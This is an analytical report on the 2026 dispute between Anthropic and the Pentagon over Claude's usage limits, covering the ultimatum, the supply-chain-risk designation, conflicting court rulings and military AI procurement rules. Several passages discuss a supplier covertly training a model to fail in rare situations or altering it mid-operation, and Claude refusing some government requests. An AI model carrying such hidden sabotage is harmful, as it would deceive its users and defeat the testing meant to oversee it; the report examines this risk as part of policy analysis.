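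The disagreement became public in January. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even by democracies. He discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Anonymous sources described the talks to reporters. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

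### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

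The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new language made "virtually no progress" because the compromise included legal wording that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) includes no reply from the Pentagon, and the draft is not public. The spokesperson may have been referring to wording like the autonomous weapons clause that OpenAI accepted a day later.

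Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose other contractors and promised to help it switch without disrupting military operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that the government would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. The formal paperwork followed the next week, and the measures differed in scope.

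| Date | Measure | What it ordered |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's post | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology; the Pentagon and some others get six months |
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | No military contractor, supplier or partner may do any business with Anthropic |
| March 3 | Formal designations under two laws | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic as a supply chain risk, including from purchases for national security systems |
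| March 5 | Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer | Pentagon offices must remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth's post was the most dangerous of these for Anthropic because it covered business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of them were unaffected.

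In the same statement he apologized for the tone of a leaked internal memo in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. He also offered the military Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until it had a replacement. Anthropic would not give up its limits, but it evidently saw reasons to be conciliatory about everything else.

The two sides kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. According to Scientific American, Michael posted on X that the talks were dead, while Amodei was reportedly trying to revive them.

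### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's main argument was that the elected President and Congress together decide what the military may lawfully do, not the unelected head of an AI company. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), it said a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability.

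The argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are reasonable. If one supplier may add its own limits to those in the law, so may others, and one of them might refuse to let its model help defend an ally it disliked. What the armed forces could do would then depend partly on which company made the best model. Broad terms such as "mass surveillance" also need interpreting, and an officer in a crisis may have no time to ask a company what it meant. Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line.

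Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a role in operations. Amodei wrote that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas", and that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and read the remark about phone calls as an offer to relax a limit when necessary.

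Amodei's distinction is real but answers only part of the objection. A ban on a category of use also bans every operation within it, and a commander who needed such an operation would experience the limit as a veto. His argument about outdated law has a similar weakness, since Congress could update the law but had not.

Anthropic's better reply is that a seller may decline to sell. If the Pentagon finds the terms unacceptable, it can buy from someone else, so no vendor has a veto. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose contractors. The argument from democratic authority gives the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor should stop using it for civilian work.

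### Michael's memorandum and control of the model

To exclude Anthropic altogether, the Pentagon had to show that the company was dangerous as well as inconvenient. Michael made that case in a four-page memo dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. He was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over that work for AI.

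Michael's first concern was technical. He wrote that AI models are hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The military would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Part of this was wrong, because Anthropic cannot access or change a Claude Gov model once the military has it. Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a court declaration on March 17. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risks of new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

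The concern about new versions is more serious. A supplier could in principle train a model to fail in rare situations that testers never think to try. The military needs new versions regularly because old models soon fall behind, and since it cannot fully check each one, it has to trust the supplier.

Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test every new version with prompts that imitate real military tasks, and that the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. The government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. It had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology already in use, and did not claim to have found any tampering.

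The government conceded that the same danger exists with every supplier of frontier models. It may be greater with OpenAI, which says it can update its safeguards while the military is using its models. If the Pentagon's concern were simply that a supplier keeps control of its models, it would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI, the company it chose instead.

### The breakdown of trust

For the Pentagon, the difference between the two companies was trust. Michael wrote that Anthropic had turned a manageable negotiation into a security threat by insisting on terms stricter than the law, using the private talks for its own publicity, and becoming hostile in the press. Another reason he gave was that, during active military operations, its leadership had questioned a use of Claude that Anthropic's own terms allowed.

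This last complaint is probably the most important militarily, because a commander who builds a supplier's model into an operation needs to know that the supplier will not have second thoughts halfway through. But the incident was small. Michael later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the legality of the use, its morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to it.

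The complaint about publicity is harder to assess. A customer might reasonably resent reading about confidential talks in the newspapers. But Hegseth and other officials also spoke publicly, and a supplier that argues openly for its own terms seems less likely to be planning sabotage than one that silently accepts the Pentagon's terms. The California court concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court in Washington was more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgment of the risk.

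Amodei thought the government's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Those descriptions could both be true, since a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and relying on such a supplier is especially risky. But the threats fit badly with a fear of sabotage. A Pentagon that believed Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models would have had little reason to force the company to supply more of them, or to tell it a week later that a new contract was close.

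### Agencies and contractors drop Claude

Federal agencies began acting on Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. Over the next week, the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools, and the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered a halt to work that used them. The housing finance regulator, which has no part in military operations, also dropped Claude.

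Parts of the military moved quickly too. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, citing the Pentagon's guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

Contractors had to decide what to do before anyone had explained the rules. Several law firms warned clients that the measures might apply broadly and suggested they reconsider working with Anthropic. Trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that contractors who had built Claude's work into their products did not know whether they had to remove it. Investors contacted Anthropic with the same worries as its business customers.

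On March 26 the California court suspended the measures it was reviewing, so these reactions show only the first month. They suggest why such a threat works. Many customers began looking for alternatives before they knew whether the order applied to them, and the order harmed Anthropic whether or not it was legal.

### The government's interest in Mythos

On April 7, less than two weeks after the injunction, Anthropic gave the government a new reason to deal with it by announcing Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside it could use the model. It later gave government partners access and paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

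Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic called the talks productive. According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic submitted to the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a Pentagon agency was apparently adopting a new model from a company that the Pentagon had just labeled a risk to its systems.

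In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were eager to get the model but had received no guidance from the White House about using Anthropic's products.

The government could defend this by arguing, with some merit, that using a model to find flaws in software is safer than relying on it in combat, where a failure could immediately kill people. But searching critical software for weaknesses is also sensitive work, since a malicious supplier could make the model overlook some of them. The dealings over Mythos therefore weaken the claim that officials feared sabotage, but not the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's contract terms, because an agency can use Mythos to protect its own networks without crossing either red line.

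### Did Anthropic's bargaining power come from safety or capability?

Anthropic had enough bargaining power that the Pentagon negotiated with it for three months and kept negotiating after the blacklisting. If the procurement argument is right, some of that power came from the company's safety work, because military buyers would value suppliers that test their models carefully.

The talks show little sign of this. Amodei based his case partly on what Anthropic's training and testing had revealed about Claude's failures, the kind of evidence safety staff produce. Hegseth found the concerns understandable but still demanded that Anthropic drop the limits. The company's long vetting did help it enter classified work, but the vetting and the cloud approvals concerned security rather than safety. No official in the record asked for Claude because of its safety standards.

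The administration did want Anthropic's capabilities. Hegseth praised them in the same meeting where he threatened the company, and both Trump and the Pentagon allowed about six months to replace a product they called a danger. Anthropic also benefited from being, by Amodei's account, the first frontier AI company on classified networks. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model there. Rival models may have been nearly as good, but they were not yet installed and approved on the systems where the military needed them.

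This second advantage could not last because the Pentagon could, in the terms of Emerson's theory, reduce its dependence by finding alternatives. It had already signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, and on the day it excluded Anthropic it made the deal that put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Mythos is better evidence of the power that capability alone gives a company. Agencies wanted it after the blacklisting, when using an Anthropic product had become politically awkward and the company could not rely on an established place on their networks.

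Neither advantage won Anthropic the terms it wanted. Its capabilities gave it more time and kept some officials talking to it, but the Pentagon accepted months of disruption rather than agree to a contract with two exceptions.

Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it more with other people. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting its request to suspend the designation. When Anthropic filed its main brief in April, nobody had filed a supporting brief for the Pentagon in that court. Many consumers also downloaded Claude after the refusal. Such support can help a company survive a refusal, even if it does not persuade the customer.

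The refusal also counts against a simple version of the dependence argument, in which any company with a large military customer eventually accepts that customer's terms. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract, so the company had already accepted a loss on that scale for policy reasons. Google had far more civilian revenue to fall back on and still accepted the Pentagon's terms. The beliefs of a company's leaders and staff seem to matter, at least when the business can survive the loss.

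### The Pentagon without Claude

The Pentagon had until the start of September, 180 days in all, to remove Claude, and it narrowly missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models, including everything on Maven, which had switched months earlier. He also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

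Michael had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success. So did Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). The BBC also learned early that month that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or connect to an inbox, rather than the models on it.

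The Pentagon has shown no public sign of relenting. In early September, Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation it was reviewing, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The separate California ruling in Anthropic's favor does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

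Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case after a panel's two-to-one decision (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On October 21, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). As of early December 2026, there was no public word of a decision on the rehearing or of new talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

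## The courts: may a supplier be excluded for its safety terms?

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. In September, the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Both judgments can stand because they apply different laws to different government measures.

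### Two laws and two definitions

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines supply chain risk more broadly.

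| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function or use | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use |
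| What the supplier loses | Work on national security systems | Contracts with the agency and subcontracts on its work |
| Warning to the supplier | None, but the Secretary must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Under both laws, the Secretary must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

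Anthropic had to file two cases, both on March 9, because only the D.C. Circuit may review exclusions under the 2018 law. The case before Lin also covered Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

The courts first diverged over whether Anthropic should get relief while it waited for a ruling. On March 26, Lin suspended the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law.

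The judges accepted that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they saw the harm as a fairly contained financial risk to one company. They weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

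The order left the legal dispute undecided, but it suggests that an excluded supplier will find it harder to get quick relief in wartime, because judges weigh the fighting in the Pentagon's favor. Even if the supplier wins a year later, it may already have lost the customers it sued to keep.

### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against protected speech. To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

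Government lawyers argued that contract negotiations are not protected speech. Lin replied that negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court had found in a case about public-sector unions. Anthropic had argued publicly about how the government should use AI in general, as well as about its own contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, so the outcome depended on the government's motive.

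Lin relied partly on what officials wrote when they announced the measures. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful. She also thought officials had little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process began, except to make an example of the company.

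Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence than the posts because it was the Pentagon's official justification and listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for distrusting the company.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years and recorded no distrust until newspapers reported the dispute.

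She also pointed to a filing in which the government said Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. She inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company the designation. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused those terms. Officials also kept negotiating after they imposed it, which suggests that they still wanted Anthropic to sign. Lin thought they might have been willing to make a quiet deal after punishing the company publicly.

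When the government acts as an employer or a customer, it has more freedom to react to speech, and courts weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose under the test anyway. At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

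### Her findings on process and statute

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Without a real emergency, the government had to give the company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With earlier notice, it could have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to Claude before the Pentagon acted on it.

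Lin held that under the older statute, an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system is someone who acts covertly, which does not describe a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. The Pentagon could, for example, have stopped buying Claude. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees also left out the explanation the law requires.

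Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Like the Pentagon's appeal to democratic authority, this argument supports changing suppliers but not the wider ban.

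### Why "manipulate" needs no bad motive

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the law's words. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the judges took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

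The majority reasoned that, under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates its product to deny a function, because it shapes Claude's design through training that makes Claude decline some requests. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but it held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this passage and the court's answer to the point that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it. The judges wrote that the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

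To show that the problem was more than theoretical, they cited Claude's past refusals of government requests and the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

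The majority's definition could cover every frontier AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI could also be covered because it says it controls the classifiers around its models on classified networks. A company that met the definition would have to rely on the law's other conditions, which require that exclusion be necessary and that milder measures be unavailable.

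Those conditions may not restrain the Pentagon much. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin applied nearly identical wording in the older law but wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives. On this point, the courts differed mainly in how far they deferred to the Pentagon on national security.

The majority was also more lenient about advance notice. Hegseth had claimed urgency to avoid warning Anthropic before excluding it. The majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon disclosed its reasons on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. It also held that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process. A supplier may therefore have to argue its case to an official who has already condemned it publicly, while it is losing customers.

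The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Both courts can therefore be right about the statutes, because Congress worded them differently.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she argued that the word must mean something similar, and that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the law's history supported this reading, because Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors". She did not think Congress had meant to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

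Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would become a national security risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon found unreasonable. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "adversary" in the older law, and it attached "maliciously" to only one verb. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control of a product, the verbs before it add almost nothing, and every supplier controls the design of what it sells. Henderson's reading gives each word a distinct meaning and better explains why a law about sabotage would carry such a severe penalty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when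 Congress's own words suggest a different kind of threat.

Since Henderson would have struck down the exclusion on this ground alone, she did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

### Which speech did each court consider?

Katsas and Rao agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company. They rejected its claim because they saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints their argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted against the company only after he refused its terms on February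 26.

The judges conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements" but read it as a complaint about how Anthropic did business. They treated the refusal as a commercial decision and reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to keep a contract it considered dangerous.

There is good reason to separate a refusal from speech, because if expressing a moral view were enough to make a refusal speech, suppliers could turn many ordinary contract disputes into constitutional cases. Anthropic's refusal expressed a moral view, but a refusal over price or delivery dates can do the same. In this dispute, however, the refusal and the speech are hard to separate. Amodei's statement of February 26 both answered the Pentagon and argued publicly against its policy. The punishment came a day later, so its timing cannot show whether the refusal or the public argument provoked it.

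The courts also considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit focused on Anthropic's long record of advocating safety and regulation, and the court's timeline is good evidence that this advocacy did not cause the exclusion. Lin focused on the company's criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. There is good evidence in the Pentagon's own memorandum that this criticism did play a part. Neither court found that Anthropic lost its military work for supporting safety laws, although Amodei had suggested this in his leaked memo.

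### How much protection does a contractor have?

Under both courts' reasoning, the Pentagon may not exclude a company for supporting a safety bill, but the company would have to prove that this was the motive. Lin had unusually good evidence because officials had announced their anger on social media. A more careful official would leave less evidence and might have another reason ready. The Pentagon now wants an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so it can cite a company's objection to the clause as that reason.

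A company that lobbies for regulation but accepts every contract term is in a stronger position than one that refuses some terms, because the Pentagon could not cite a refusal as its reason for excluding the company. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore protects support for safety laws better than it protects red lines. It may encourage companies to give up their red lines so they can keep lobbying with less risk of exclusion.

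Even a company that proves retaliation cannot make the Pentagon buy from it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully, and observed that it could quietly decline future contracts with firms that displeased it. A company that fails to win its next contract may never learn why.

Lin's ruling protects a company's sales to civilian agencies, and its sales to defense contractors for work unrelated to the military. These sales could be worth far more than a Pentagon contract. If the ruling survives on appeal, the Pentagon will find it harder to threaten them. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, though, the Pentagon can still threaten the company's military work, including work done through contractors such as Palantir.

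### The evidence that others were silenced

Lin also considered how the government's measures affected people outside Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told her that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI might cause a catastrophe. She also cited the trade associations' fear of similar treatment.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Both groups were friends of the court, outsiders who file a brief to support one side, and nobody cross-examined them. In the passages Lin cited, neither group identifies anyone who withdrew a statement or stopped lobbying. The 38 employees were still willing to criticize the government in a public filing, although people too frightened to speak would not have joined them. The trade associations wrote more about canceled contracts and compliance than about speech.

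Lin did not need stronger proof, because the legal test is whether the measures would deter an ordinary person, even if they silenced no one. The government had not contested the point. It argued only that an injunction was unnecessary because Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Lin attributed this to the protection of her earlier order. The order is only part of the explanation, because it never suspended the designation under the 2018 law, and Anthropic kept speaking while that designation was in force.

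Fifteen briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, from groups including Catholic moral theologians, former senior security officials and associations of technology companies. Thayer's was the only one for the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, but no other frontier AI company filed one under its own name. Fear of the Pentagon could explain this, but so could rivalry, since the other companies stood to gain Anthropic's military business. Although OpenAI filed no brief, its leaders had publicly criticized the designation.

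### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any need to show hostility. It also objects that the judges excused the lack of advance notice, leaving an American supplier with less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations receive. On speech, it relies on Lin's finding that the Pentagon's own words were direct evidence of its motive.

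In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are too few to predict much from, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin over speech make full-court review plausible.

The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, so the exclusion remains in force. Lin's ruling may not be final either. The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

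A rehearing could also help Anthropic without helping companies that lobby for safety law. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of "manipulate", it could cancel the exclusion without deciding the speech claim. Suppliers could then insist on their terms with less fear of exclusion under this law, but they would know no more about how to prove that the Pentagon had punished them for their politics.

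## Purchasing rules: what the Pentagon requires of AI suppliers

The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion because the company had refused a term that the Pentagon considered essential. Purchasing rules determine which terms officials insist on, and they are also a direct test of the procurement argument. Some rules call for evidence that a model behaves safely, others remove the limits that suppliers set on their own models, and two presidential and Pentagon memoranda from 2026 do both.

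| Rule | Safety evidence it calls for | Supplier limits it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (2023) | Testing and senior review of autonomous weapons | None |
| Security authorization for cloud systems | Proof that a system protects military data | None |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Security standards and model assessments | None |
| Pentagon AI strategy memorandum (January 2026) | Benchmarks, but for "objectivity" | Any limit on lawful use |
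| Draft clause for civilian agencies (March 2026) | Protection of government data | Any limit on lawful use |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Testing across all national security agencies | Any power to disable a model or change it without approval |
| Senate defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 (not law) | Weapons testing standards and incident records | None |

### Rules that call for safety evidence

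Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the targets. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that these definitions have not settled what counts as an autonomous weapon.

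In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive requires weapons to work as intended, operate only within a set area, allow humans to stop them, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, as the Department of Defense explained when it revised the directive in 2023.

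The directive binds the Pentagon's own weapons programs. It affects an AI company only if the company's model becomes part of a weapon, because the program office or prime contractor would then need test results from the company. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review by senior officials in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or officials had granted waivers.

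Most military uses of frontier models fall outside the directive. For example, a model that ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from isn't covered, because it is not a weapon. The directive also has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Even strict enforcement would therefore create little work for safety staff at OpenAI or Google.

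Security authorization, the accreditation a system needs before it can run on a military network, affects these companies much more. The requirements apply to whoever hosts the model and get stricter as the data gets more sensitive. The Pentagon's security officials check compliance by looking for ways that intruders could get in, data could leak or the service could fail. They don't test the model's accuracy, so a model that often mistakes hospitals for barracks could still pass if it ran on secure servers.

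This requirement can delay a sale, as it apparently did with ChatGPT Mil. It gives influence to a company's security engineers, but not particularly to the people who study whether a model deceives its users or makes dangerous mistakes.

Congress has asked for more evidence about the models themselves. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and to form a team that assesses the models it uses. Trump signed it in December 2025.

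Such a team could check suppliers' claims independently, as Shanahan and Khlaaf wanted. It would strengthen safety staff most if an unfavorable assessment could stop a purchase, but Pentagon officials still decide what to buy.

### The January memorandum and "any lawful use"

Hegseth set out very different priorities in his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated January 9. He ordered the Pentagon's purchasing chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order binds Pentagon officials, who pass the requirement on to suppliers. It sets up no outside check on whether a use is lawful.

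In the memorandum, Hegseth also told CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The other primary criterion was "model objectivity", for which CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks. He defined a lack of objectivity as ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. A benchmark for bias could find some real errors, but it would not show whether an agent exceeds its authority or how often it misreads intelligence reports.

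Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing, certification and slow security authorizations among the "blockers" to eliminate, and wanted Pentagon offices to accept each other's authorizations quickly. In a speech days later, he called barriers such as testing "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

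He created a board that meets monthly to remove these barriers, under Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, and any test required only by a contract.

There is a reasonable case for delivering new models quickly. They often make fewer mistakes, so soldiers who must use a year-old model may be less safe. A slow approval process also favors whichever supplier gets through it first, as Anthropic did on classified networks. But Hegseth set a deadline for delivering new models without introducing faster tests or a minimum level of reliability.

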